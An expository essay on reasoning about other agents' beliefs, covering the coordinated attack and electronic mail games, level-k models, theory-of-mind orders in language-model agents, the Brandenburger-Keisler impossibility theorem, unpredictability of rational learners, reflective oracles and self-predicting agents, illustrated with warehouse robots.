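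If both generals attack, each believes that the other is attacking and knows that he himself is, so each believes that both are. If they also commonly believe that they both reason like this, each can infer that the other believes that both are attacking, and the inference repeats at every level. They will therefore both attack only if they have common belief that they will, and messages that may get lost cannot produce this belief, however many get through.

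Lederman imagines the generals explaining to their queen that seventeen messages were not enough. Rubinstein also found the corresponding result for the electronic mail game hard to accept, and suggested that it seems paradoxical because humans do not reason by mathematical induction.

### Coordinating without common knowledge

Lederman's own solution is to drop the assumption that the agents commonly know each other to be rational. Suppose that Blue has sent one message and thinks there is a 60% chance that Red is reckless, meaning that it goes to the crate after a single message even though this loses on average. Otherwise, Blue thinks, Red is sensible and goes only after sending two. The probability that Red comes is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 9/19 = 15/19, and the crate is worth

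15/19 − 2 × 4/19 = 7/19

to Blue, so Blue goes. A sensible Red that thinks Blue probably has these suspicions will also go, once it has sent two messages. Neither robot needs to be reckless, or even to think that the other is.

Lederman concludes that common knowledge of rationality is a simplification that makes the mathematics tractable, not something that rational agents must have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his later, more radical argument that people never have common knowledge. In it, Alice and Bob look at a mast that is 300 cm tall. For all Alice knows, it looks 299 cm tall to Bob, and if it does, then for all Bob knows, it looks 298 cm tall to Alice. After 200 such steps, they reach the possibility that the mast is only 100 cm tall, so they lack common knowledge even that it is taller than 100 cm. The philosopher Daniel Immerman replies that the chain breaks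 if they know that certain heights are impossible, for example because somebody has stolen every mast between 100 and 300 cm.

Human behaviour doesn't settle whether common knowledge is necessary. Lederman cites experiments in which people coordinate after a few messages, and treats this as good sense. Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, treat similar behaviour as a mistake. They tested 802 people in a new coordination game and found that participants tried to coordinate with even the shallowest shared knowledge, despite huge penalties for failure. The two views can be reconciled because the right choice depends on the penalty. A robot that risks only a wasted trip can reasonably rely on its partner after two messages, but one that would be crushed by the crate if it lifted alone probably shouldn't.

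Agents can also settle for probable agreement. In 1989 Dov Monderer and Dov Samet defined common p-belief, which replaces knowledge with a probability. A fact is common p-belief if everyone considers it at least p likely, everyone considers it at least p likely that everyone does, and so on. Common p-belief can be enough for coordination when p is high.

For instance, suppose the radios send no confirmations. Red sends one message when the dock is open, and it arrives 90% of the time. If Blue goes to the crate whenever it gets the message, the expected value of going is 0.9 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 for Red, so Red goes. When Blue gets the message, it knows Red is coming, so it goes too. The robots have fewer levels of knowledge than before but coordinate better, because Red no longer has to interpret a missing reply.

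The robots could follow the same rule with the confirmations switched on. Red would go whenever the dock was open, and Blue whenever it had received any message. Red's payoff would average 0.35 per day, and Red could gain only another 0.055 by staying away when it got no reply. Robots that commit to the rule in advance, or ignore gains that small, will meet at the crate on 90% of the days when the dock is open, while robots that recalculate after every missing reply will not meet at all.

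### Agents that stop reasoning early

Level-k models assume that agents reason through only a limited number of steps. A level-0 agent follows a simple rule without thinking about anyone else. A level-1 agent chooses its best response to a level-0 agent, a level-2 agent to a level-1 agent, and so on. In a variant called the cognitive hierarchy model, each agent assumes the other could be at any lower level.

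In *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, Strzalecki (2014) applied such models to the electronic mail game. Suppose that level-0 robots always go to the crate. A level-1 Red then goes whenever the dock is open, and a level-1 Blue goes whenever it has received a message. A level-2 Red that has sent one message and received no reply carries small boxes if it is sure that Blue is level 1, because Blue has probably received nothing. It goes to the crate if it thinks there is at least an 11/30 chance (about 37%) that Blue is level 0, because the chance that Blue will come is then at least two thirds.

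Agents' beliefs about each other's limits therefore matter more than the limits themselves. If every robot assumes that the other is exactly one level below it, robots at higher levels need more messages before they go to the crate. A level-20 Red, for example, goes only after sending more than ten, and no number is enough for every level. Strzalecki proves that if robots at high levels think it likely enough that the other is at a much lower level, there is some number of messages after which robots at all levels can go. This remains true if some robots can reason without limit, as long as they make up less than a third of the population and know their share of it. But if level-0 robots never go to the crate, none of the others will either.

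An experiment by the economist Colin Camerer, which Strzalecki discusses, suggests that this kind of coordination may not last. People played a version of the game several times with changing partners. In the early rounds very few chose the safe option, and nobody did so after seeing six or more messages. But in later rounds people wanted more and more messages before taking the risk, until they wanted more than the experiment allowed. They may have learned to reason further, or learned that their partners did. Artificial agents that play the game thousands of times might also lose the ability to coordinate.

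### When deeper reasoning gets in the way

Agents can also fail to coordinate when no messages get lost, simply because they reason to incompatible depths. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, studied this in language-model agents with different orders of theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others and use them in prediction:

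- An order-0 agent treats its partner as part of the surroundings and chooses whatever looks best in the current situation.
- An order-1 agent predicts what an order-0 partner would do and chooses the best response.
- An order-2 agent predicts what an order-1 partner would do and chooses the best response.

In general, an order-k agent in situation s chooses the action a that maximises Q(s, â, a), where â is the action that an order-(k − 1) partner would take and Q is the joint value of the two actions to the pair. These agents are like level-k reasoners who are certain that their partner is exactly one level below them.

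In one of the tests, two agents choose A or B at the same time for 15 rounds. Each gets 5 points if their choices differ and nothing if they match. In the simplest version, each agent remembers only its partner's last choice, and the game starts as if both had just made the same choice. If that choice was A, they reason like this:

| Order of the agent | What it expects its partner to choose | What it chooses |
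|---|---|---|
| 0 | A again | B |
| 1 | B | A |
| 2 | A | B |

Each additional order reverses the choice, so agents of even order switch and agents of odd order stay. The pair succeeds only if one switches and the other stays, so one order must be even and the other odd. Once their choices differ, an agent of any order expects its partner to repeat the same choice, so it repeats its own, and the pair scores in every round. If both orders are even or both are odd, the agents make the same choice every time.

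With orders from 0 to 2, a pair is matched in this sense only when the orders are exactly one apart, so two agents of the same order are mismatched. Mu and colleagues tested all the combinations using Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta. They also tested the agents on two navigation tasks, in which they had to reach separate targets without blocking each other, and on a version of *Overcooked* in which they made onion soup in a symmetrical kitchen. In these tasks fewer steps are better, and a failed attempt counts as 30 steps in navigation or 100 in cooking.

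| Task | Matched pairs | Mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing differently, one-round memory | 75 points | 0 points |
| Choosing differently, longer memory | 75 points | 0 to 22 points |
| Navigation, wider grid | About 6 steps | 23 to 30 steps |
| Navigation, narrower grid | 7 to 8 steps | About 30 steps |
| Cooking | 44 to 51 steps | 84 to 100 steps |

The scores of 75 and 0 follow from the rules of the game, so they mainly confirm that the model carried out the reasoning assigned to it. The navigation and cooking results are more informative because those tasks allow many more situations and actions. These results suggest that mismatched orders are a practical problem wherever two agents have to get out of each other's way.

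The problem is smaller when there are more ways to succeed. In a version with three options, any two different choices earned points, and the researchers also made the model's output more random. Mismatched pairs with one-round memory then averaged between 40 and 66 points. One matched pairing, of order 1 with order 2, averaged only 46.5, less than most mismatched pairs. The researchers changed the number of options and the randomness together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

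### When both partners adapt

An agent usually doesn't know its partner's order in advance, so Mu and colleagues built an adaptive agent that estimates it. Before each move, the agent works out what a partner of order 0, 1 or 2 would do. It selects one of these predictions and chooses the best response to it. After seeing the partner's move, it records an error for every order whose prediction was wrong.

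The researchers tried two ways of selecting the prediction. Follow-the-Leader uses the order with the fewest errors so far. Hedge selects an order at random, but multiplies an order's weight by about 0.37 after each error, making that order less likely to be selected.

Follow-the-Leader and Hedge both worked well with partners of a fixed order. In the two-option game with one-round memory, Follow-the-Leader scored 75 with partners of order 0 or 2 and 70 with partners of order 1. The 5-point difference is consistent with it assuming order 0 at the start and losing the first round. The agent can't distinguish order 0 from order 2 in this game, but it doesn't need to, because they always lead to the same prediction. Hedge was slightly less successful, scoring 70 to 73.

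Two Follow-the-Leader agents, however, scored 0 together. In the first round, each treats the other as order 0, expects it to switch, and stays, so both stay. Only order 1 fits that behavior, so in the second round each treats the other as order 1, expects it to stay, and switches. Both switch, which fits only orders 0 and 2. All three orders now have one error each, and the cycle repeats. Each agent is trying to estimate a fixed order that the other doesn't have, and both make the same correction at the same time.

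Two Hedge agents averaged 68 points because their random selections soon led them to different choices. They did much better than two Follow-the-Leader agents in both navigation tasks and about as well in cooking.

Two identical agents with no source of randomness always fail the two-option game if they start from the same position, because they always make the same choice. Neither deeper reasoning nor a better method of estimating each other's order would help. They need some difference between them, such as a standing rule that Red takes A and Blue takes B. With that rule they would score 75 without attributing anything to each other.

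## An attribution that contradicts itself

Deeper reasoning and lost messages are not the only obstacles to beliefs about beliefs. Brandenburger and Keisler (2006), in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, found a belief about another agent that looks ordinary in each of its parts but that the agent cannot consistently hold:

Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

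In this sentence, what an agent "assumes" is its strongest belief, the one that implies all its others. Suppose Blue has narrowed Red's position to aisle 4 or 5. Blue then believes that Red is in aisle 4, 5 or 6, and not in aisle 9. But it assumes only that Red is in aisle 4 or 5, because its other beliefs about Red's position follow from that one. An agent can have many beliefs about another agent but only one assumption, so "Bob's assumption" refers to a single belief that is either right or wrong.

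### Yes leads to no, and no leads to yes

Does Ann believe that Bob's assumption is wrong?

Suppose Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. She thinks Bob assumes that she believes this. She does believe it, and she knows that she does, so she has to regard his assumption as right. This contradicts the supposition, so Ann does not believe that Bob's assumption is wrong.

Suppose instead that she doesn't believe Bob's assumption is wrong. She still thinks he assumes that she does. She can tell that this is false, so she has to regard his assumption as wrong, and the answer is yes.

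Since both answers fail, Ann cannot have the belief that the sentence attributes to her. Bob's part of the sentence is consistent on its own. Holliday and Pacuit (2016) point out in *Beliefs, Propositions, and Definite Descriptions* that Ann might be a contrarian who rejects whatever Bob believes, and Bob might believe this about her. The contradiction arises only when Ann believes that Bob assumes this.

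Bertrand Russell found a similar contradiction in the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If that set is a member of itself, it isn't, and if it isn't, it is. Set theorists concluded that some descriptions do not define a set. Brandenburger and Keisler conclude that there are descriptions of Ann that Bob cannot assume, at least in a model that also lets Ann believe that he assumes them.

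### A small belief model

A belief model lists the states of mind that each agent could be in. In each state, an agent considers at least one of the other agent's states possible, and the model specifies which. Ann believes a statement about Bob if it is true in all the states she considers possible for him. She assumes it if it is true in those states and no others.

| State | What the agent considers possible |
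|---|---|
| Ann 1 | Bob 1 |
| Ann 2 | Bob 1 or Bob 2 |
| Bob 1 | Ann 2 |
| Bob 2 | Ann 1 or Ann 2 |

Bob's assumption is wrong if he has ruled out the state Ann is in. Let D be the statement "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong". In Ann 1, she is sure that Bob is in Bob 1, where he has ruled out Ann 1, so D is true. In Ann 2, she thinks Bob may be in Bob 1, where he considers Ann 2 possible, so D is false. Bob has no state in which he considers only Ann 1 possible, so he never assumes D. Brandenburger and Keisler call a statement like D a hole, because it is about one agent and true in some state, but the other agent never assumes it.

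We can try to fill the hole by adding Bob 3, a state in which Bob considers only Ann 1 possible and so assumes D. To let Ann believe that he assumes D, we also add Ann 3, a state in which she considers only Bob 3 possible. But in Bob 3 he rules out Ann 3, so D is true in Ann 3 as well as in Ann 1. Bob considers only Ann 1 possible, so he no longer assumes D. If we change Bob 3 so that he considers Ann 3 possible too, D becomes false in Ann 3, and again he doesn't assume D. The repair fails because changing whether Bob considers Ann 3 possible also changes whether D is true there.

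### The theorem behind the sentence

Brandenburger and Keisler prove that no belief model is complete for its own first-order language, meaning that every model has a hole at some statement in that language. The language contains every statement built from the model's basic relations, including who considers what possible, using "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some".

Counting proves this for finite models. If each agent has n states, there are 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty collections of the other agent's states to assume, which is more than n when n is at least 2. But the theorem also covers infinite models, where counting need not be an obstacle. Brandenburger and Keisler construct infinite models that are complete for languages that do not mention what the agents consider possible. The difficulty comes from letting agents form assumptions about one another's beliefs.

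The theorem also narrows down where to look for a hole. Every model has one at one or more of these statements:

- a statement that is always true
- Bob rules out nothing
- Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing
- Bob believes that Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing
- Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong (D)
- Bob assumes D

The contradiction arises only if the model has a state in which D is true. The first four are on the list because a model with no holes at them must have such a state.

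### The argument in a few lines

Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, give a shorter proof of the contradiction. Write Rₐ(x, y) if Ann, in state x, considers Bob's state y possible, and R_b(y, x) if Bob, in state y, considers Ann's state x possible. Let p be any statement about Ann. Let x₀ be a state in which Ann believes that Bob assumes p, and considers at least one state possible for him. Finally, define

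q(x) = there is some y such that Rₐ(x, y) and R_b(y, x)

In words, q is true if Ann thinks Bob may be in a state where he considers her actual state possible. It is the opposite of D. In x₀, p and q must be both true or both false:

- If p is true in x₀, take any y that Ann considers possible. In y, Bob considers every state in which p is true possible, and x₀ is one of them, so q is true in x₀.
- If q is true in x₀, Ann considers possible some y in which Bob considers x₀ possible. In y, Bob considers only states in which p is true possible, so p is true in x₀.

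Now let p be O(q), where O is any operation that turns one statement into another. The two steps give

q(x₀) if and only if O(q(x₀))

This makes q(x₀) a fixed point of O, a statement whose truth value O leaves unchanged. If O is "not", then p is D, and q(x₀) would have to be true exactly when it was false. No statement can meet that condition, so "not" has no fixed point, and Ann has no state in which she believes that Bob assumes D.

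The mathematician F. William Lawvere published a general fixed-point argument in 1969 that covers Russell's paradox and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Abramsky and Zvesper show that the argument about Ann and Bob reduces to Lawvere's, and that adding people between them does not remove the contradiction. For example, it still follows if Ann believes that Carl believes that Bob assumes the corresponding statement about her.

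### Ways out and their costs

Since the contradiction depends on "not", one remedy is to remove that word from the agents' language. Brandenburger and Keisler prove that complete models exist for a language that keeps "and", "or", "every", "some", "believes" and "assumes". Abramsky and Zvesper explain that this works because, without "not", making q true can never make O(q) false, so a consistent fixed point exists. Agents can still express some negative facts about actions. If Red's only options are the crate and small boxes, "Red will carry small boxes" can replace "Red will not go to the crate". But the agents cannot express D, so Bob can assume that Ann thinks he may be right about her, but not that she thinks he is wrong. This is a serious loss for an agent that has to bargain or avoid being outguessed.

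Another remedy keeps "not" but restricts which sets of states an agent can assume. Brandenburger and Keisler treat the states as points in a space and let agents assume only compact sets, which roughly means sets that include their boundaries. For example, if Ann may stop anywhere along a ten-metre aisle, Bob can assume she will stop at or before the five-metre mark, but not strictly before it. In these models D is not compact, so Bob cannot assume it either. Mertens and Zamir's universal type space is compatible with the theorem because it depends on similar mathematical restrictions. The restriction causes few problems in practice, but it is hard to justify as an account of reasoning, since Bob seems able to think about the sets it excludes.

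Dropping "assumes" and keeping only "believes" also removes the contradiction. Brandenburger and Keisler build a model in which each agent, in each state, is certain of exactly one state of the other, and every state is covered. So for any statement that is true in some state, there is a state in which the other agent believes it. The proof above fails at its first step, because a Bob who merely believes p may have ruled out some of the states in which p is true, including Ann's. Agents can still describe what Bob believes, but they can't say that he believes nothing more, so they can't specify what he still considers possible. That can affect Blue's choice between two routes that are equally good if Red does what Blue expects, when one is safer if Red does something else. Blue has a reason to prefer the safer route only if it has not ruled out that Red will do something else.

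Holliday and Pacuit doubt that dropping the strongest-belief operator fixes the underlying problem. They replace "Bob's assumption" with "the strangest proposition that Bob believes" and derive the same contradiction. In their view, the contradiction arises from describing a belief instead of stating its content. If a trusted friend tells Ann that the strangest thing Bob believes is false, she can accept this without knowing what Bob believes. Their argument does not refute Brandenburger and Keisler's result, which concerns a language that has no such descriptions once "assumes" is removed. But agents that communicate in ordinary language constantly use descriptions, such as "the last message Blue sent", so removing one operator would not protect these agents from the contradiction.

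A modeller can also require completeness in only one direction. Given any list of Bob's states, the modeller can give Ann one state for each non-empty collection of them, which leaves her with no holes. The theorem therefore does not apply to an engineer who models Blue from outside and whom Blue does not model. The impossibility arises only when both agents must be able to assume everything about each other.

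### Without circular statements or self-knowledge

Karimi (2018), in *A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory*, first posted in 2016, argues that a paradox remains even if statements that refer back to themselves are banned. The argument follows one published in 1993 by the philosopher Stephen Yablo, about an endless list of sentences each claiming that all the later ones are untrue. Karimi imagines an endless series of pairs of players, A₁ and B₁, A₂ and B₂, and so on. Each A believes that the B in the same pair assumes that every later A believes their own partner's assumption is wrong.

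Suppose A₁ thinks B₁ is right. Then every later A, including A₂, thinks its own partner is wrong. But B₂ assumes that every A after A₂ thinks its own partner is wrong, and they all do, so A₂ should think B₂ is right. Suppose instead that A₁ thinks B₁ is wrong. Then some later A thinks its partner is right, and the first argument applies to that pair.

This informal argument needs stronger premises than the original, because it infers what is true of the later players from what A₁ believes about them. Philosophers also dispute whether Yablo's list avoids circularity. The contradiction also requires infinitely many players. In a finite fleet, nobody comes after the last pair, so the last B's assumption is trivially true. The last A can accept it, and every earlier A can consistently think their partner is wrong.

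The informal version of Ann's reasoning also relied on her knowing her own mind, which suggests a comparison with a puzzle of G. E. Moore's. Ann can't sensibly believe "It is raining but I do not believe it", even though it may be true of her. If she did, she would believe that it was raining. Because she is aware of her own beliefs, she would also believe that she believed it was raining, which contradicts the second half of the sentence.

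Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, asks whether the belief about Bob fails for the same reason. "Bob assumes D" resembles Moore's sentence because it can be true although Ann can't believe it. Yamada accepts that the two are related in a generalised sense, because any statement that an agent cannot truly believe is equivalent to that statement plus "and the agent does not believe it". But this family is very broad, and Yamada finds an important difference in the cause. Moore's sentence is impossible to believe only if the agent is both consistent and aware of what it believes. Consistency alone prevents Ann from believing "Bob assumes D", because the formal proof does not involve her beliefs about her own beliefs.

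A robot with no access to its own beliefs could therefore believe a Moore sentence, though the belief would be false. It could also avoid Holliday and Pacuit's version, which requires agents to know what they do and do not believe. But it still could not believe that its partner assumed D.

### What a robot could run into

The theorem allows two working agents to hold consistent beliefs, as Ann and Bob do in every state of the four-state model above. A hole is an assumption that an agent never makes, and an agent can work well without making it.

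A robot could, however, be unable to believe something true about its partner. Suppose we add Bob 3 to the model but not Ann 3. In Bob 3, Bob assumes D, but Ann has no state in which she believes that he does. If Blue were in such a state and reported it, Red could store the message but could not consistently treat it as a full account of Blue's assumption, and would have to leave open some other possibility about Blue. A third robot, Green, could believe the report, because D is about Red's beliefs and not Green's.

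The limit matters more to anyone who wants a guarantee covering every belief a partner could have. Some theories in game theory need such complete models. Brandenburger and Keisler cite two that use them to explain when rational players will reason backwards from the last move of a game, and both have to restrict what the players can assume. Brandenburger and Keisler leave open whether some logic can express ideas such as "Ann believes that Bob is rational", allow complete models for every game, and still support the standard solutions. Most working robots are far from this limit because they consider only a short list of hypotheses about a partner. They are more likely to fail because the list omits what the partner actually does.

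## Why rational agents may be unable to predict each other

Red can learn to predict Blue only if one of its hypotheses fits Blue's behaviour. This is hard to ensure when Blue is also learning about Red because, as Young (2007) writes in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, "the act of learning changes the thing to be learned". Red acts on what it has learned about Blue, and Blue sees this and changes its behaviour, so what Red learned goes out of date. In some games this never stops, even if both robots are perfectly rational and play for ever.

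### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each turn a coin to heads or tails at the same time. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. In a warehouse version, Red and Blue each choose aisle 1 or aisle 2 every morning. Red wants to be in the same aisle as Blue so it can draw power from Blue's battery, and Blue wants to be in a different aisle to prevent this.

| Matching pennies | Blue: aisle 1 | Blue: aisle 2 |
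|---|---|---|
| Red: aisle 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Red: aisle 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, since one of the robots would always rather switch. If Blue chooses aisle 1 with probability q, aisle 1 is worth q to Red and aisle 2 is worth 1 − q. Red is willing to randomise only if these are equal, at q = 1/2. The same holds for Blue, so in the only Nash equilibrium both robots choose each aisle with probability 1/2. Each can then predict the other's probabilities exactly, but not which aisle the other will choose. In the results below, "predicting" an agent means predicting its probabilities.

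### When the payoffs are private

Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) showed that even this kind of prediction can fail if the players are slightly unsure of each other's payoffs. In its example, the prizes are an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a coke and a bag of chips, and neither player knows how much the other likes each one. For the robots, suppose Red gets 1.03 for meeting Blue in aisle 1 and 1 for meeting it in aisle 2. Blue's payoffs also differ a little from those in the table, and each robot knows only its own payoffs.

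Red is now indifferent only if 1.03q = 1 − q, which makes q about 0.4926. Red's forecast of q depends on its initial beliefs and the moves so far. The first ten rounds could have gone only finitely many ways, so the forecast for round 11 can take only finitely many values. But Red's payoffs could have been any numbers within some range, so the chance that a forecast exactly matches the value at which Red is indifferent is zero. A rational Red that is not indifferent goes to the better aisle for certain, and the same is true of Blue.

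Suppose both robots also forecast well. If Red is certain to choose aisle 1, Blue expects this and chooses aisle 2. Red expects that, so it chooses aisle 2 as well, which contradicts the assumption that it would choose aisle 1. Every other pair of definite choices fails in the same way, so in every round at least one robot's forecast is badly wrong.

James Jordan had used this kind of argument in 1993 for players who care only about the current round. Patient players are harder to analyse, because they might follow long conditional plans that are predictable at least some of the time. Foster and Young's proof for patient players starts from the fact that either robot can guarantee itself about half a point per round by tossing a coin. The two payoffs add up to about one, so if both robots forecast accurately, neither can expect much more than half. But if Red were nearly certain to choose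 aisle 1, Blue could foresee this, win the round, and toss coins afterwards, which would give it more than half. Both robots must therefore randomise for many rounds in a row. That again requires them to be exactly indifferent, which has probability zero.

The theorem holds for any initial beliefs, any degree of patience, and any learning rule based on the observed moves. At least one player never learns to predict, meaning that their average squared forecasting error does not shrink to zero, and play does not settle near an equilibrium. The main version applies to two-player games of pure conflict in which the players randomize over all their actions in every equilibrium. If the disturbances to the payoffs follow a normal distribution, this failure has a positive probability in any finite game, because the disturbed payoffs might resemble those of matching pennies.

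An outsider may predict the robots better than they predict each other. If each robot responds only to how often the other has used each aisle, the long-run frequencies approach the equilibrium. An engineer could then forecast what share of Red's visits next year will be to aisle 1, even though Blue never learns to predict which aisle Red will choose tomorrow.

The result depends on the robots being exactly rational. If Blue tosses a fair coin, aisle 1 is worth 0.515 to Red and aisle 2 is worth 0.5. If Red tosses a coin too, it loses on average only 0.0075 per round compared with choosing aisle 1. Two robots that ignored losses this small could both toss coins and predict each other perfectly. So the theorem is much stronger evidence about ideal agents than about practical ones, which tolerate small losses.

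### The grain of truth

Foster and Young were responding partly to a more hopeful theorem, published in 1993 by the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. It concerns players who begin a repeated game with a probability for each strategy the other might be using, and update these probabilities by Bayes' rule. If each player gives the other's actual strategy a positive probability, however small, their forecasts become accurate and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer called this condition a grain of truth. It works because updating shifts probability to the true hypothesis from any false one whose forecasts keep differing from it.

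The condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose each robot believes that the other chooses an aisle by tossing a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. After ten rounds, Red's estimate of Blue's bias makes one aisle look slightly better, so Red chooses that aisle with certainty. A few rounds later, the estimate has changed and Red switches. Red's choices therefore depend on the history of the game, but Blue considered only coins with a fixed bias. Each robot, by responding rationally to its own beliefs, behaves in a way that the other's beliefs rule out.

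Adding Red's actual strategy to Blue's list doesn't solve this, because it changes Blue's beliefs, and Blue's best response may then be a strategy missing from Red's list. Adding that strategy to Red's list may in turn change Red's best response. The grain of truth problem is to find a class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs over that same class.

Some small classes of strategies contain the best responses to beliefs about their members. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a grim trigger strategy cooperates until somebody defects, and then defects for ever. Suppose the class contains one such strategy for every round in which a player might start defecting unprovoked, and one that never defects unprovoked. If Red thinks Blue will probably start defecting in round 10, Red's best response may be to start in round 9, and that strategy is also in the class. But a robot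 with these beliefs could not recognise a partner that forgives. The class of all possible strategies would include forgiving ones, but it is too large to give each strategy a positive probability.

The class of all strategies that a computer program can follow also fails. Suppose a program could compute Red's forecasts, and those forecasts gave some probability to every strategy in this class. Blue could then run the same program and always go to the aisle where Red thought Blue was less likely to be. Blue would be following a program, so Red should learn to predict it, but Red's forecast would be wrong every morning. Red's forecasts therefore cannot be computable, and a robot that acts on them may be following a strategy outside the class.

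### Four conditions that conflict

The economist John Nachbar argued in 1997 and 2005 that this is a general difficulty. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise Nachbar's results as a conflict between four conditions. In repeated games like matching pennies, no class of strategies meets them all:

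- **Learnability.** Each player learns to predict the other.
- **Caution and symmetry.** If a strategy is in the class, so are simple variations on it, such as the same strategy with the two aisles swapped.
- **Purity.** For every strategy in the class that randomises, there is one that does not, and that always takes an action to which the randomising strategy gave at least some minimum probability.
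- **Consistency.** Each player always has a response in the class that is at least nearly the best available.

The conflict arises roughly as follows. Consistency means that the class contains a good response to Red's beliefs. Purity means that it also contains a version of this response without coin tosses, and symmetry means that it contains a strategy for Blue that always goes to the opposite aisle from Red. If Blue uses that strategy, learnability means that Red eventually predicts it. But then Red would win by changing aisles, so its response was not a good one.

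### A reflective oracle

Wyeth and colleagues solve the grain of truth problem with a reflective oracle, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer. Programs can use a reflective oracle to check whether a given program is more than, say, 50% likely to produce a certain output, even if that program also uses the oracle.

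The oracle must answer "yes" if the true probability is above the stated figure and "no" if it is below. To prevent contradictions, the oracle may answer at random, with any probability of "yes", when the two are equal.

Suppose Blue asks whether its chance of choosing aisle 1 is more than 50%. If the answer is "yes", it goes to aisle 2, and if the answer is "no", it goes to aisle 1.

| How often the oracle answers "yes" | How often Blue chooses aisle 1 | Correct answer |
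|---|---|---|
| Always | Never | No |
| 70% of the time | 30% of the time | No |
| 50% of the time | 50% of the time | Either |
| Never | Always | Yes |

Only the third row is consistent, so the oracle has to answer this question by tossing a fair coin. The contradiction about Ann and Bob arose because "not" has no fixed point when the only values are true and false. With probabilities, "not" takes x to 1 − x, so 1/2 is a fixed point.

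The oracle also ends the regress in which Red simulates Blue, which simulates Red, and so on. Red can ask the oracle about Blue without running Blue's program. To choose between two aisles whose expected values to it are V₁ and V₂, on a scale from 0 to 1, Red can write a small program that outputs "aisle 1" with probability

(V₁ − V₂ + 1)/2

and ask whether this probability is above 1/2. If aisle 1 is better, the answer is "yes", and if aisle 2 is better, it is "no". If they are equally good, the oracle chooses for Red, possibly at random. This is how players with no reason of their own to randomise can end up tossing coins in matching pennies.

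### What the oracle achieves

Wyeth and colleagues' class contains every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can follow. It includes all ordinary computable strategies and best responses to beliefs over the class itself, so it solves the grain of truth problem. In a repeated game whose rules they know, players who give every strategy in the class some probability eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium, even if they don't know each other's payoffs.

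A second result covers players who do not know what game they are in, or even that there are other players. Ordinary Bayesian players may wrongly believe that exploring is too dangerous, and so never discover their mistake. The players in this result use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Over time, the probability that each player's strategy is within any given margin of its best response approaches 1.

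Nachbar's results don't apply to the class because it violates purity. Put all the programs in a numbered list, and consider a strategy that in round t makes a query about program t and does the opposite of what the answer implies. Every deterministic strategy in the class is somewhere on the list, and in the round matching its number it takes an action that the contrary strategy is certain to avoid. So no deterministic strategy in the class can stand in for the contrary one in every round, which purity requires at least one to do.

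Foster and Young's theorem does not apply to Wyeth and colleagues' framework because it adds arbitrary real numbers to the payoffs, whereas the framework only includes games that a program can describe. The oracle can also shift the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value, because it distributes the missing probability from programs that never produce an output. Wyeth and colleagues' assumption about payoffs is the more realistic one, since actual robots store payoffs to a limited number of digits. But this alone would not help two ordinary robots much, because their forecasts would still almost never have exactly the values that make the robots indifferent between actions.

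Real agents could only approximate the oracle. Wyeth and colleagues prove that a program can produce guesses that converge on the answers of a suitable reflective oracle, but nobody running the program can tell how close its current guess is.

The players must also share an oracle, which is a stronger assumption than it may appear. In the stag hunt, suppose each robot goes to the crate if the oracle says that the other is more than 7/8 likely to go. Answering "yes" to both robots makes both answers true, and so does answering "no" to both. A shared oracle has to pick one of these pairs of answers for both robots. With separate oracles, Red might get "yes" and Blue "no", and Red would wait at the crate alone. Wyeth and colleagues concede that a shared oracle is hard to justify in general, and suggest that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture. Their result shows that rational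 agents can have consistent beliefs about each other, but an oracle outside the agents partly coordinates them.

### Agents that predict themselves

Most theories of rational agents treat an agent's own choices as coming from outside the world it is trying to predict. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole world, including the agent and any others. The agent updates its beliefs both when it observes something and when it acts, so its own action can be evidence about another agent.

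It is good evidence if the two agents are similar. They may run copies of one model, or they may have arrived at the same solution to the same problem. Meulemans and colleagues measure similarity within a world by

log [P(policy and surroundings together) / (P(policy) × P(surroundings))]

where the surroundings include the other agents. For example, suppose Red thinks that each robot is equally likely to run program A or program B. If it is sure that both run the same one, "both run A" has probability 1/2, whereas multiplying the separate probabilities gives 1/4. The ratio is 2, which is one bit of similarity. If the programs are unrelated, the ratio is 1 and the similarity is zero. A world where both robots run one program also takes less to describe than a world with two different programs, so agents that favour simple hypotheses start out expecting some similarity.

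In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent, Red, plays a single round against an exact copy of itself. The copy makes the same choice as Red, so each gets 3 if Red cooperates and 1 if Red defects. Red should cooperate if it treats its choice as evidence of what its copy will do, although mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

The similarity need not be perfect. Let p be the probability that Blue makes the same choice as Red, whichever choice that is. With the payoffs used above for the prisoner's dilemma, Red can expect

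- from cooperating: 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p
- from defecting: 1p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p

Cooperating is better if 3p > 5 − 4p, or when p exceeds 5/7 (about 71%). The threshold depends on the payoffs. Meulemans and colleagues use 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which raises the threshold to 3/4.

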